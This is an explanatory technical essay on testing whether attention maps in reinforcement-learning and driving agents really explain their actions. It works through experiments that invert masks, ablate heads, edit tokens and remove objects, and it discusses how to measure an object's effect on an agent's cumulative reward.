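*Visual Explanation using Attention Mechanism in Actor-Critic-based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Itaya, Hirakawa and colleagues (2021), contains a harsher test. Their agent, Mask A3C, has separate branches for the policy and the value estimate. Each branch computes a mask, which gives every location a number between 0 and 1, and multiplies its features at each location by that number. Unlike softmax weights, the mask values needn't sum to 1, so lowering one doesn't raise the others.

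Itaya and colleagues replaced each number $M$ in the policy mask with $1 - M$, which makes bright areas dark and dark areas bright, and let the agent play 100 episodes. The table shows mean scores for the agent with masks in both branches and for an agent that moves at random.

| Game | Mask as learned | Policy mask inverted | Random moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 640.0 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 5,314.1 | 194.4 | 247.8 |
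| Space Invaders | 19,212.5 | 420.2 | 142.1 |
| Beamrider | 27,671.1 | 2,063.9 | 356.5 |
| Fishing Derby | 34.3 | −74.7 | −93.1 |
| Seaquest | 6,701.9 | 280.6 | 82.8 |

The mean score fell by over 92% in every game where it stayed positive, and in Fishing Derby it came close to the score of random play. The policy therefore depends on the mask. Itaya and colleagues conclude that the mask's bright areas are useful for getting a high score.

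The conclusion is plausible, but inverting the mask strengthens the features it had suppressed as well as weakening those it had highlighted. If the mask is 0.9 over the ball and 0.1 everywhere else, inverting it cuts the ball's features to a ninth of their strength and makes all the others nine times as strong. The policy layer has never received such input, so the score might collapse even if the ball's features had stayed intact. To separate the two causes, one could lower only the high weights in one run and raise only the low weights in another. Because the inversion changes the whole mask at once, it also can't rank the objects inside a high-weight area.

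The same test can't check the value mask. After training, the value estimate no longer influences the choice of moves, so inverting its mask wouldn't change the score, whether or not the map was misleading. We would have to compare the value estimates instead.

### Removing heads from a Minecraft agent

VPT (Video PreTraining) is an agent with 250 million parameters that plays Minecraft from the image on the screen. It learned first from 70,000 hours of video of people playing, then by reinforcement learning with the goal of making a diamond pickaxe. It has four attention layers of 16 heads, and its attention weights cover the last 128 frames, about six seconds, rather than the objects in a frame.

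*Interpretability in Action* (Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues, 2024) describes how Joseph and colleagues (2023) removed VPT's heads one at a time by replacing each head's output with its average. Removing one head in the first layer clearly changed the logits (the scores that the softmax turns into action probabilities) for attacking as opposed to other actions, but it did not affect whether the agent completed its tasks.

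Part of the reason may be that a given change in a logit has less effect on a probability that is already close to 100%. When VPT stands in front of a tree, its probability of attacking is often above 99.99%. Lowering the logit by 2 would reduce a probability of 99.99% to 99.93%, and the agent would go on chopping, whereas the same change would reduce a probability of 50% to 12%.

Jucys and colleagues ran a finer version of the test on 300 recorded frames of play. For each frame, they set each of the 8,192 numbers that the heads output to zero, one at a time. The edits had a noticeable effect only when the agent was uncertain, and none when the probability of attacking was close to 0% or 100%. The pattern was almost the same with logarithms of the probabilities, so the researchers don't think scale alone explains it.

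The choice of frames therefore matters when testing an attention map. An edit to the weights that has no effect while the agent walks down an empty corridor may change which way it turns at the next junction. The average effect over all frames will mostly reflect frames in which the agent had little to decide.

Removing heads one at a time also does not show what they do together. When Jucys and colleagues reset VPT's memory at every step, so that it could attend only to the current frame, the agent barely managed to chop one log and could not craft anything. This agent needs to attend to past frames, although it could still complete its tasks without an important head.

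Counting completed tasks is also imprecise. VPT obtains diamonds in about 20% of episodes, and over 100 episodes that rate has a standard error of four percentage points, so a real drop of several points could easily go unnoticed. Because one episode takes about 15 minutes of processor time, Jucys and colleagues relied mostly on action probabilities.

They also did the reverse, changing what the agent saw and checking whether the attention maps responded. They replaced 128 consecutive frames with plain red, which effectively wiped the agent's memory. The maps showed little of the effect, but the action probabilities changed. The probability of attacking recovered within a few frames, while the less certain choice of where to point the camera took much longer. In another test, they showed the agent the same frame 1,000 times, and one head kept attending to every fourth frame. That pattern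 comes from the network rather than from anything in the scene.

### Editing values in a robot policy

The robot-control policy of Zheng and colleagues gives the clearest comparison between a token's attention weight and its effect on success. Each of its 50 action tokens represents one future movement, and the robot carries out only the first five before planning again. The first and last action tokens together receive 5.4% of the attention within the plan, a little more than the 4.0% they would receive if it were spread evenly.

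Zheng and colleagues edited these tokens in every layer while a simulated robot attempted each of five kitchen tasks 50 times. They either removed the two end tokens and rescaled the other weights, set the end tokens' value vectors to zero, or changed the direction of those vectors to match value vectors from another observation, keeping their length the same. They also changed the direction of the value vectors for pairs of tokens near the start of the plan.

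| Edit | Successes in 250 attempts | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 113 | |
| Remove the first and last tokens | 121 | +3.2 |
| Set their values to zero | 120 | +2.8 |
| Replace the directions of their values | 104 | −3.6 |
| Replace those of the third and fourth tokens | 42 | −28.4 |
| Replace those of the third and fifth tokens | 50 | −25.2 |

Replacing the end tokens with value vectors from two other observations lowered the success rate by 7.2 and 3.2 points. If success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns 0, these differences are changes in the undiscounted return. Tokens that received slightly more attention therefore had a small effect, while tokens that don't stand out on the attention map had an effect several times larger.

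The comparison isn't quite fair, because the robot carries out the movements of the third, fourth and fifth tokens but never reaches the last one. Editing two tokens from the middle of the plan that the robot also doesn't carry out would show how much of the difference this explains, but Zheng and colleagues have not run that test. They also warn that the end tokens may matter in particular tasks, since replacing their values changed success by −18 to +14 points, depending on the task.

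The experiment also gives a real example of a larger change in actions having a smaller effect on return. With the two other observations, replacing the end tokens changed the robot's movements by 0.016 and 0.017 on average (root mean square). Replacing the interior tokens changed them by only 0.006 but reduced the number of successes far more. Even a small change in movement may make the robot miss a drawer handle, while a larger one may do no harm.

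The start marker, which resembles an attention sink, gave different results. Setting its value to zero raised the number of successes from 107 to 140, a gain of 13.2 points, and a second run gave a gain of 6.0 points. Removing the marker and rescaling the other weights gave a gain of 3.6 points, and replacing its value with that from another observation gave no gain. The last result suggests that the marker adds nearly the same vector in every scene, which shifts the robot's movements and slightly reduces its success. The marker's large weight therefore affected performance, even though it didn't correspond to any object in the kitchen. Zheng and colleagues report the gain for this one trained network and don't claim that it holds for others.

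They also ran shuffling tests on the weights between action tokens in three of the tasks. Out of 150 attempts, the robot succeeded 58 times with its normal weights but five or six times when they shuffled the weights or made them equal. By Jain and Wallace's reasoning, this is strong evidence that the weights matter.

Zheng and colleagues also replaced the weights with a fixed pattern, estimated from other tasks, that depends only on how far apart two tokens are in the plan. The robot succeeded 64 times. The policy needs weights with roughly this shape, but in these three tasks the weights didn't need to change with the current scene. In two other tasks, the fixed pattern reduced successes from 23 to 14 and from 34 to 21 out of 50. So even if shuffling the weights destroys performance, that doesn't prove that the attention map explains an individual decision. We should also test whether the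 agent does worse with the average map than with the map for the current scene.

Two runs of the same unedited policy from the same starting points differed in the outcome of 7% to 11% of attempts, because of small numerical differences in the computation. Zheng and colleagues therefore compared each edited policy only with the unedited policy from the same run.

### A planner with only one route

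Attention weights are most trustworthy when the network can get the information only through attention. Feng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) studied such a network in *Learning When to Abort in Transformer Planning*. They trained it to find paths through a fixed graph, a set of nodes joined by one-way links, by predicting the next node. They also trained it to output an abort token whenever the last step used a link that doesn't exist. The network learned from example paths, not reward.

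To recognise a false step, the network must know both the current node and the one before. Giving each node its own score and adding the two can't work in general. Suppose the graph has links from $p$ to $i$ and from $p'$ to $i'$, but none from $p$ to $i'$ or from $p'$ to $i$. Then for any scores $f$ and $g$,

$$[f(p) + g(i)] + [f(p') + g(i')] = [f(p) + g(i')] + [f(p') + g(i)]$$

The two real links have the same combined score as the two false ones, so no cutoff can separate real from false. The network has to combine the two nodes non-additively.

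The networks in the main tests have a single attention layer with two heads. Everything after attention works on one position at a time, so information about the previous node can reach the current position only through an attention weight. In the head that attended more to the previous node, the weight on that node averaged 0.58 after a false step and 0.17 after a real one. The networks gave the abort token an average probability of 99.7% on held-out paths with a false step added. Feng and colleagues intervened on the previous-node information and concluded from the results that it drives the decision to abort.

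Even here, the weight shows only which node the network retrieves information from. Most of the difference between real and false steps appears in the output of the feed-forward layers after attention, where the network combines the two nodes. A weight of 0.58 on the previous node therefore doesn't show whether the step was allowed, although readers who knew about the pattern could make a good guess.

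### Cutting a link in Box-World

The link from a key to its lock is harder to cut in the Box-World agent than in this planner because there are many more routes between them. If the key and the lock each appear in nine entities, with no overlap, each head has 81 weights from the key's entities to the lock's. In an agent with four heads that applies its attention block twice, cutting the link completely means setting 648 weights to zero and rescaling the rows.

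Even then, information about the lock can reach the key's cells through a third cell in the second pass. We can close this route by removing the lock's cells from every row except their own. But this hides the lock from most of the network, so the result will reflect the arrow on the map less and the lock itself more.

A fair test would compare the cut with a control, such as removing the same amount of weight from floor cells in the same rows. It would focus on moments when the agent holds a key that fits two locks, since most other steps involve no real choice. If the arrow matters, cutting the link to the correct lock should change which lock the agent walks to much more often than the control does. The same runs should record the value estimate, because the agent might use the link only to predict its return. They should also record whether the agent solves the level. With 250 levels,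 a solve rate of 98% has a margin of about two percentage points, so a modest loss would be visible.

If cutting the key-to-lock weights changes nothing, the agent may have found the lock another way, or the network may compute what those weights represent but never use it. Cutting weights can't distinguish between these explanations, because the lock is still in the agent's input in both cases.

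## Testing by removing or altering objects

If we hide the lock itself, the agent receives no information about it, so no head or layer can pass any on. An agent that still heads for the same cell either didn't depend on the lock or could get the same information from another object. The test only requires changing the agent's input and observing its actions, so it works equally well for agents that pool their entities, agents with an output token and agents without attention.

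### From a map to a score

The test starts with a falsifiable written hypothesis, such as the earlier one that the lock with the largest weight in a given head also has the largest action effect. The hypothesis should specify the head, the row and the kind of moment before anyone sees the results, because an agent with four heads and two passes through the attention block produces eight maps to choose from.

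Next, we alter one object and keep everything else the same. We can delete the object, move it, change its colour or speed, or add a new one. Deleting an object means removing its entry if the agent receives a list of objects, or filling in its pixels if the agent receives an image. Within a single frame, hiding an object from the agent and removing it from the world produce the same input, so they have the same effect on the agent's action. The results can differ once the episode continues, because a hidden object can still affect later states and rewards.

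We then run the network on both versions and measure the action effect. For a planner that outputs a speed and a path instead of action probabilities, we measure the difference in speed in metres per second and the difference in path in metres.

Removing or altering an object may change cumulative reward even when the object is irrelevant, so we need a noise floor. We can estimate it by making many edits that shouldn't matter, such as reordering the list of objects, and taking a high percentile of the resulting changes in reward. We count an object as relevant if its effect is above this floor.

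Finally, we compare the relevant objects with those the map flags. Precision is the share of flagged objects that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant objects that the map flags. If a map flags four objects, and three of them are among the five relevant ones, precision is 75% and recall is 60%. We need both numbers because a map that flags everything has perfect recall.

A graded version of the test needs no cut-off between relevant and irrelevant. *CAMAL* (2026), which trains attention with segmentation masks, removes pixels from the most attended to the least and records how quickly the model's confidence falls. A faster fall suggests a better ranking. It also does the reverse, inserting pixels in the same order. The later stages of removal are harder to interpret, because an image with most of its pixels missing is unlike anything the network saw in training.

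### A fish in Seaquest

Mott and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in 2019 by adding an object. They wanted to know whether the things their Atari agent attended to influenced its actions or were only correlated with them. Enemies in Atari games tend to appear at regular times and places, so an agent could memorise when to shoot and still attend to the enemy, even though it didn't need to do so to choose its action.

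Researchers pasted an extra fish into the frames of Seaquest, a submarine game. They placed it at the left edge of the screen at the start of an episode, where no fish had appeared in training. The agent attended to the fish, moved towards it, fired and turned away. The fish existed only in the picture, so the shot couldn't destroy it, and the agent turned back and fired again.

The second shot is good evidence against a memorised routine, since the agent could not have learned in training to fire twice at that spot at that moment. But the published example is a single sequence with a large, unusual change. The example shows that the agent can respond to an object it attends to, but not that an object with twice the attention weight of another has a larger effect, or that objects with little weight have none.

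Mott and colleagues also compared the attention maps with saliency maps made by blurring. They let the agent play more than 200 normal frames, then fed it the last frame many times, each time with a small blur at a different point. With $X$ as the original frame and $X'_{ij}$ as the frame blurred at position $(i, j)$, the two saliency values are

$$S_\pi(i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \pi(X'_{ij}) - \pi(X)\rVert^2, \qquad S_V(i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big(\hat V(X'_{ij}) - \hat V(X)\big)^2$$

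The first measures the change in the action probabilities, and the second measures the change in the value estimate. Squaring makes small changes look even smaller. If a blur moves 10 percentage points of probability from one action to another, the total variation is 0.1 but $S_\pi$ is only 0.01.

In the Ms. Pac-Man example, the head whose bright area matched $S_V$ attended to points further ahead along possible paths through the maze. In a comparison agent without the attention bottleneck, the value estimate responded mostly to the displayed score. The match between attention and blur-based saliency supports Mott and colleagues' reading of the attention maps. However, blurring one frame is a weak way to hide an object from the attention agent, because its memory still holds information from more than 200 frames in which the object was sharp. The object's full effect could therefore be larger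 than the saliency map suggests. Mott and colleagues caution that the attention maps "do not necessarily tell the whole story of decision making".

### Forty-six claims about Atari agents

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) searched 90 papers and found 46 claims based on saliency maps in 11 of them. In all 46, researchers took a bright area to be the agent's focus, and in 40 they used it to explain the agent's behaviour. The researchers ran a further experiment for only three of the claims. In one case, the researchers added a pellet beside the route that a Ms. Pac-Man agent usually took. The agent ignored it and repeated its moves from training, which supported their suspicion that it had memorised the route.

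Nine of the claims were based on attention weights, and Atrey and colleagues counted none of these as tested. Five of the nine came from Mott and colleagues, including the claim that the Space Invaders agent sets up "trip wires" on both sides of its ship and dodges when a bullet crosses one. The fish experiment is not evidence for or against that claim.

Some claims could hardly be tested at all. One said that a Seaquest agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues recommend rewriting such claims in a fixed form:

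$$\{\text{objects } X\} \text{ are salient} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the agent has learned } \{\text{representation } R\}, \text{ resulting in } \{\text{behaviour } B\}$$

Atrey and colleagues wrote three hypotheses in this form and tested them on convolutional agents that played Breakout and Amidar, a game in which the player covers a maze while avoiding enemies. These agents had no attention weights, so the test covered three kinds of saliency map instead, one based on gradients, one on blurring and one on masking whole objects. The researchers used Toybox, a re-implementation of Atari games that lets them change the game's state directly, so every altered frame is one the game could draw.

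| Hypothesis from the saliency map | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Breakout agent recognises a gap in the bricks and aims the ball at it | Shift the bricks sideways, with or without moving the ball and paddle | The saliency of the gap depended on where it was |
| The Amidar agent uses the displayed score as a guide through the maze | Reset the score, randomise it, freeze it or make it count down | Rewards changed, but the saliency of the score hardly did |
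| The Amidar agent recognises nearby enemies and avoids them | Move enemies closer or further away | Saliency was almost unrelated to distance |

In Breakout, the gap in the bricks became less salient when Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks left and more salient when they shifted them right. An agent with a general concept of a gap should treat it the same way in both places. They recorded saliency after each shift but not where the ball went, so the test does not rule out that the agent aims at gaps on the side where its play usually opens them.

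In the score experiment, the altered displays lowered the agent's reward by different amounts over the first 1,000 steps, often because the agent died early. The agent therefore depended on the display, as the saliency map indicated. But the map highlighted the display about equally whether the agent played well or badly. For the object-masking maps, the correlation between the change in saliency and the change in reward was between 0.04 and 0.27, so the maps didn't show how changes to the display affected reward.

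The enemy experiment shows why interventions are useful. In ordinary play, the saliency maps made by blurring were somewhat brighter on nearby enemies, with correlations between saliency and distance of −0.19 to −0.32. When Atrey and colleagues intervened to move the enemies, the correlations ranged from −0.13 to 0.13, so something else that varies with distance during play could have produced the original pattern. As in Breakout, though, this tested what changes the map. Finding out whether the agent avoids nearby enemies would require hiding an enemy and watching where the agent goes.

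Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses but not for confirming them. This advice also applies to attention maps, but the study's numerical results can't be carried over because the two kinds of map are calculated differently.

### Early evidence in favour of PlanT's attention

Driving planners that take lists of objects as input are well suited to removal tests. PlanT, the predecessor of PlanT 2.0, receives nearby vehicles and pieces of its route as boxes and predicts four future positions of its own car from one output token. Renz, Chitta and colleagues (2022) scored each vehicle by summing the attention weights from the output token to that vehicle over all layers and heads. They concluded that the weights reliably identify the most relevant vehicle.

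The PlanT paper tests its ranking of vehicles on the rule-based expert that PlanT learned to imitate, rather than by removing vehicles from PlanT's own input. At each step, the expert sees only the highest-ranked vehicle. The expert brakes for one vehicle at a time, so it can drive normally if the ranking always puts the right one first. The result is the expert's driving score as a percentage of its score when it sees every vehicle.

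| Vehicle shown to the expert | Relative driving score |
|---|---|
| Nearest vehicle | 29.13 |
| Vehicle whose removal most changed the plan of PlanCNN, a convolutional planner | 82.83 |
| Vehicle with the most attention from PlanT | 96.82 |

This is strong evidence that PlanT's attention is usually highest on the vehicle that the expert needs to avoid. In one example, PlanT gave the most attention to a vehicle it would have hit if it hadn't braked, although that vehicle was behind two nearer cars, which were driving away quickly. Renz and colleagues also show a failure, in which PlanT gave the most attention to a car close behind it and missed the relevant vehicle.

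But the score measures how useful the map is to another driver, and PlanT may not depend on the same vehicle. The score also doesn't penalize false alarms, because when no vehicle requires braking, the expert can drive safely whichever one it is given. The comparison with PlanCNN doesn't show that attention works better than removal either, since both the network and the method differ. Removing vehicles from PlanT's own input would have separated the effect of the method from that of the network.

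In *Object Importance Estimation using Counterfactual Reasoning for Intelligent Driving*, Gupta, Biswas and colleagues (2023) compared PlanT's attention with human judgement. They showed 188 licensed drivers short bird's-eye videos of simulated traffic and asked them to mark every vehicle or pedestrian they would watch out for if they took over the car. At least five people watched each of the 409 videos, and an object counted as important if three or more marked it.

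The table gives average precision, which is higher when a ranking places important objects near the top. The two methods based on altered scenes use LAV, a different driving agent.

| How objects are ranked | Average precision |
|---|---|
| All equally important | 0.159 |
| Change in LAV's plan when the object disappears | 0.466 |
| PlanT's attention | 0.572 |
| Risk of collision if a vehicle suddenly stops, speeds up or changes lane | 0.621 |
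| Nearness to the car | 0.630 |
| Gupta and colleagues' combined method | 0.710 |

Lusvarghi and Gozalvez cite both studies as evidence that attention can be an accurate guide to safety-related relevance. The second study is less favourable, because PlanT's attention did worse than ranking objects by distance, even though the nearest-vehicle rule had done badly in Renz and colleagues' test. The results differ because people watch whatever is close, whereas the expert needs to attend to the one vehicle it might hit.

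Removal on its own matched people's judgments less closely than every other method except the baseline that treats all objects as equal. This is no reason to distrust it as a measure of what a driving agent depends on, because Gupta and colleagues asked people to include objects that could become dangerous. A car driving steadily in the next lane, for example, may be worth watching even though it doesn't affect the current plan.

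### Removing each object from 80,000 driving scenes

Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026) tested attention against its effect on the planner's own output. They placed a car controlled by PlanT 2.0 in simulated traffic on two maps and collected more than 80,000 scenes, each a single frame. In every scene, they removed each object in turn and recorded how the planned speed and path changed. Let $v$ be the planned speed with everything present, $v_o$ the planned speed without object $o$, and $D_o$ the average distance between corresponding points of the two planned paths. The object's relevance is

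$$R_o = \max\!\left(\frac{|v - v_o|}{2.0\ \text{m/s}},\ \frac{D_o}{1.5\ \text{m}}\right)$$

and an object is relevant if $R_o$ is greater than 1. The maximum allows an object to matter in either of two ways. A slow lorry on a single-lane road lowers the planned speed, while the same lorry on a two-lane road may cause an overtaking manoeuvre at almost unchanged speed.

The two constants are noise floors. PlanT 2.0 tags every object with its position in the input list, so reordering the same objects can slightly change the plan. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez measured these differences in separate simulations and used the 99th percentiles as the constants.

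They then combined the attention weights in three ways. "Last" averages the weights of the final layer's eight heads. "Sum" adds the weights of all heads in all eight layers, as Renz and colleagues did. "Rollout" multiplies the weights across layers, adjusting for residual connections. Each method gives an object one score, summed over the output tokens that determine speed and steering.

The method ranks the objects from highest to lowest score and divides each score by the next one down. It then flags every object above the first drop where this ratio exceeds a threshold, $\beta$.

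| Object | Attention score | Ratio to next score | Change in speed (m/s) | Shift in path (m) | $R_o$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car ahead | 6.0 | 1.50 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Car crossing from the left | 4.0 | 1.05 | 5.0 | 0.3 | 2.5 |
| Slow lorry in the next lane | 3.8 | 3.80 | 0.6 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Parked car | 1.0 | – | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

With $\beta = 1.1$, the first large enough drop comes after the car ahead, so the method flags only that car, and precision and recall are both 0. With $\beta = 2$, the first large enough drop comes after the lorry. The method then flags three objects, two of them relevant, so precision is 67% and recall is 100%. With $\beta = 4$, the method flags nothing.

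Across the real scenes, raising $\beta$ generally increased precision and lowered recall. Last, which uses only the final layer's map, as people often do in practice, did worst on both measures at every threshold. Sum had higher recall but lower precision than Rollout. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez attribute this to multiplication favouring objects with high weights in many layers, while addition also picks up objects with a large weight in only a few heads, whether or not that weight affects the plan.

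They broke down the results for Sum by road type. A scene counts as an intersection if the car is approaching one and within 50 metres of its centre.

| Measure | Straight road, one lane each way | Straight road, several lanes each way | Intersection, one lane each way | Intersection, several lanes each way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall with one relevant object | 98.3% | 90.5% | 85.5% | 85.3% |
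| Recall with two relevant objects | – | 48.6% | 48.1% | 47.6% |
| Precision with one object flagged | 27.9% | 25.1% | 52.0% | 50.9% |
| Precision with two objects flagged | 25.8% | 18.5% | 49.4% | 47.3% |

The recall figures use $\beta = 1.1$ and the precision figures use $\beta = 2.0$, the settings at which Sum did best on each respective measure. No single setting achieved both results.

On single-lane straights, attention seems to identify the relevant object well when there is one, but it is a poor guide to whether there is one. Recall was nearly perfect, while precision was below 30%. Recall only counts scenes that contain a relevant object. These roads never contained more than one, and the method almost always flagged it, so most of the false alarms probably came from scenes in which removing any one object changed little. One object still has the highest attention score in such a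 scene, and the method flags it if the drop to the next score is large enough.

This would also reconcile the low precision with Renz and colleagues' score of 96.82. Their expert had to see the right vehicle only when there was something to brake for, and seeing an irrelevant one the rest of the time did not lower its score.

The cut-off may explain the recall of about 48% with two relevant objects. At $\beta = 1.1$, the method stops at the first drop in score of more than about a tenth, so it may often flag only one object. In that case recall can't exceed 50%, even if the second relevant object has the second-highest score. The figures are close to what we would see if attention nearly always found one of the two and the cut-off then excluded the other. Counting how often both relevant objects have the top two scores would show whether the ranking or the cut-off causes the low recall. In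 an example from Lusvarghi and Gozalvez, two slow cars block both lanes, but the method flags only the one in the planner's own lane.

They also measured how sharply each method separates relevant from irrelevant objects, using scenes in which all three attention methods had found every relevant object. They divided each relevant object's score by the average score of the irrelevant ones. At the 95th percentile, this ratio was about ten times larger for $R_o$ than for attention, so attention scores greatly understate how unequal the effects are. This alone doesn't make the ranking wrong, since squaring every attention score would widen the gaps without changing the order.

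### Why the car ahead receives so much weight

The high recall on single-lane straights comes mainly from a tendency to flag the vehicle directly in front. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez suggest that PlanT 2.0 acquired this tendency from PDM-Lite, the rule-based expert it learned to imitate. PDM-Lite sets its speed with the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that uses its distance from the object ahead and their difference in speed.

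According to *PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025), the planner receives the speeds of other vehicles but not its own. If the car ahead is faster than the speed the planner would choose on an empty road, removing that car should change the plan little. But the network can only establish this by reading the car's speed through attention. Some of the false alarms may therefore reflect useful information gathering, like the weight on the distractor lock in the invented Box-World scene.

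This tendency can be misleading at intersections. In another of Lusvarghi and Gozalvez's examples, attention flags a car in front that is already leaving the junction and misses one crossing the planner's path. Precision is still higher at intersections than on straights. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez attribute this to the greater number of possible conflicts. More of the objects there affect the plan, so a flagged object is more likely to be relevant.

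The link to the expert is a plausible but untested explanation. One could test it by training the same network to imitate a driver that pays more attention to side roads, then checking whether the attention weights change.

### Weak points of the driving test

The noise floors are high. The speed floor of 2.0 m/s is 7.2 km/h, so an object that makes the planner slow down by 6 km/h counts as irrelevant. The path covers only the next 20 metres, in steps of one metre. If a parked car causes a lane change that starts 10 metres ahead and moves the path steadily sideways by 3.5 metres, the average shift over the 20 points is 0.96 metres, which is below the path floor. Some objects that count as false alarms could have real effects of this size, and lower floors would raise the measured precision of attention.

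The test can also mark irrelevant objects as relevant. Each floor is a 99th percentile, so up to 2% of irrelevant objects might exceed one of them by chance. If these errors were independent, a scene with ten irrelevant objects would have up to an 18% chance of at least one false positive. The true rate may be lower, because removing one object probably disturbs the list less than reordering it. Even so, a few of the second objects that attention missed may be false positives. Repeating the analysis with different floors would show how much the conclusions depend on them.

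The scenes are also snapshots, so they don't show later effects. A cyclist who has no effect on the plan now may determine it two seconds later, and a change in one planned speed may vanish at the next update. Neighbouring frames from the same simulated drive look alike, so 80,000 frames provide fewer than 80,000 independent tests. Removing objects one at a time also misses objects that have the same effect on the plan, because removing one leaves the others in place.

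Removing an object can create a scene unlike those the agent saw in training. Ordinary traffic with one car removed is still familiar, but other edits can produce stranger scenes. Gerstenecker and colleagues altered a scene in which roadworks, marked by a warning sign with cones behind it, block the lane. When they removed the cones and left the sign, the planner PlanT 2.0 failed to steer around it. They conclude that the planner reacts to the cones and ignores the sign. But the roadworks in training did not look like a sign without cones, so the planner may use the sign only in combination with cones. Removing the sign and keeping the cones would help show whether the planner uses the sign.

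Their other edits show that the planner can behave oddly outside its training data. It steered as if to avoid the roadworks even when they were in the opposite lane. In a scene where a parked car is about to pull out, it correctly planned to slow down as it approached, but when they started the planner's vehicle less than 6 metres from the parked car, it planned to drive at 36 km/h. The expert had never been that close before the car pulled out, so the training data contained no example to copy. A large action effect in such a scene may be due more to the unfamiliar input than to the object.

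For agents that use sensors, the edit itself can leave traces. Gupta and colleagues removed vehicles from LAV's input by deleting the laser-scanner points inside each vehicle's box. In one case, removing a truck made LAV plan to slow down, which they attributed to an error in its prediction. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) describes a more careful procedure for camera images. It compares three image-editing models on a sample of 100 edited frames. Annotators rated how well each edit removed the object and filled in the background, whether it also removed the object's visual side effects, and whether it left the rest of the frame alone. Even when an edit is rated highly, a network could still react to flaws that people don't see. Moving an object far away instead of deleting it is a useful second check, because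 the two edits are unlikely to be unfamiliar to the network in the same way.

The largest gap is between this planner, which learned by imitation, and a relational agent trained by reinforcement learning. PlanT 2.0's recall and precision may not carry over to an agent trained on a different objective, especially as Benabdelouahad and colleagues found that changing the reward function alone caused large shifts in attention. The same study would take little compute in Box-World. A level with a path of four boxes and four distractor branches of three boxes each contains 16 boxes and a loose key, so one frame needs 18 runs of the network, one with everything visible and one with each object painted over. Repeatedly moving a box that the current key can't open, by one cell each time, would supply a noise floor.

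## Measuring an object's effect on cumulative reward

To measure an object's effect on cumulative reward, we have to hide it and let the agent keep playing. Painting over each object in a single Box-World frame would show only which ones affect the agent's next move. Some changed moves don't reduce reward, and the agent can often undo a large mistake a few steps later, but a very small change can reduce reward a lot if it recurs at every step.

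### How changed actions add up to lost reward

We can write the return effect as a sum over the agent's actions. Let $v(s)$ be the expected return from state $s$ when the agent sees everything, and let $q(s,a)$ be the expected return if it takes action $a$ once and then continues with everything visible. Taking action $a$ lowers the expected return by $c(s,a) = v(s) - q(s,a)$, which is zero for an action as good as the agent's usual play and negative for a better one.

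Now let the agent play a whole episode with object $k$ hidden. Because $q(s_t,a_t)$ is the expected value of $r_t + \gamma v(s_{t+1})$, every $v$ except the first cancels when we add up the costs:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(v(s_t)-r_t-\gamma v(s_{t+1})\big)\Big] = v(s_0)-\mathbb{E}[G_0] = \Delta^G_k(s_0)$$

The expectations are over episodes with the object hidden. The derivation assumes that $v$ is zero once the episode ends and that $s$ contains everything that affects what happens next, including the agent's memory.

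In the road-sign example, a wrong turn lowers the return by 10 at the second junction but doesn't change it at the first, so hiding the arrow lowers the return only at the second junction.

Small effects can also accumulate. Suppose an agent must walk 100 steps along a ledge to earn 10, and any wrong step ends the episode with nothing. If hiding the line that marks the edge raises the probability of a wrong step from 0 to 1%, the action effect is only 0.01 at each step. But the chance of reaching the end falls to $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, so the return effect is 6.3. If the agent can instead undo a wrong step by stepping back, the mistake delays later rewards by two steps. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this reduces the remaining return by about 2%. Without discounting, the delay doesn't change the return if ordinary steps earn 0.

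Beechey and colleagues (2023) calculated contributions exactly in a small grid and found a subtler mismatch. In one square, the agent's horizontal coordinate contributes more than its vertical one to the probability of the best move, yet the two contribute equally to return. Knowing the horizontal coordinate also makes the agent more likely to choose the worst move, which cancels the advantage. Looking only at the probability of the chosen action would miss this second effect.

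### Running whole episodes

In a closed-loop test, we first identify the object by its role, such as "the box that guards the gem", so that we can keep it hidden if it moves. We hide it from the agent starting with the first frame, because an agent with memory could otherwise remember it. The environment's rules, rewards and objects stay the same. The agent plays from the same set of starting levels with the object visible and with it hidden, and we compare the average returns.

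With $n$ independent episodes in each condition and variances $\sigma^2_{\text{vis}}$ and $\sigma^2_{\text{hid}}$, an approximate 95% interval for the return effect is

$$\bar G_{\text{vis}} - \bar G_{\text{hid}} \;\pm\; 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{vis}} + \sigma^2_{\text{hid}}}{n}}$$

In the invented two-lock scene, every episode with the correct lock visible ends with a return of 11 or −1. The variance of the return is $12^2 \times 0.95 \times 0.05 = 6.84$ with both locks visible and $12^2 \times 0.99 \times 0.01 = 1.43$ with the distractor hidden. About 550 episodes per condition would give an interval of ±0.24 around the distractor's estimated effect, whose true value is −0.48. Halving the interval would take about 2,200 episodes per condition. The correct lock's effect is much larger, at 11.30, so about 20 episodes per condition would be enough to detect it.

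Reusing random seeds can reduce the number of episodes. If returns in matching episodes tend to rise and fall together, their difference varies less:

$$\mathrm{Var}(G_{\text{vis}} - G_{\text{hid}}) = \sigma^2_{\text{vis}} + \sigma^2_{\text{hid}} - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(G_{\text{vis}}, G_{\text{hid}})$$

Ideally, one random number between 0 and 1 would determine the choice of lock in both episodes of a pair. Suppose that when the agent sees both locks, it opens the distractor if the number is below 0.05, and when the distractor is hidden, it does so if the number is below 0.01. The outcomes then differ in only 4% of pairs, by 12 points each time. The variance of the difference falls from 8.27 to 5.53, and about 370 pairs give the same interval of ±0.24.

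Sharing seeds will probably help less with real agents, because the random numbers no longer match once one episode takes more steps than the other. Seeds also don't remove all noise, since even two runs of Zheng and colleagues' unedited robot policy differed in some outcomes.

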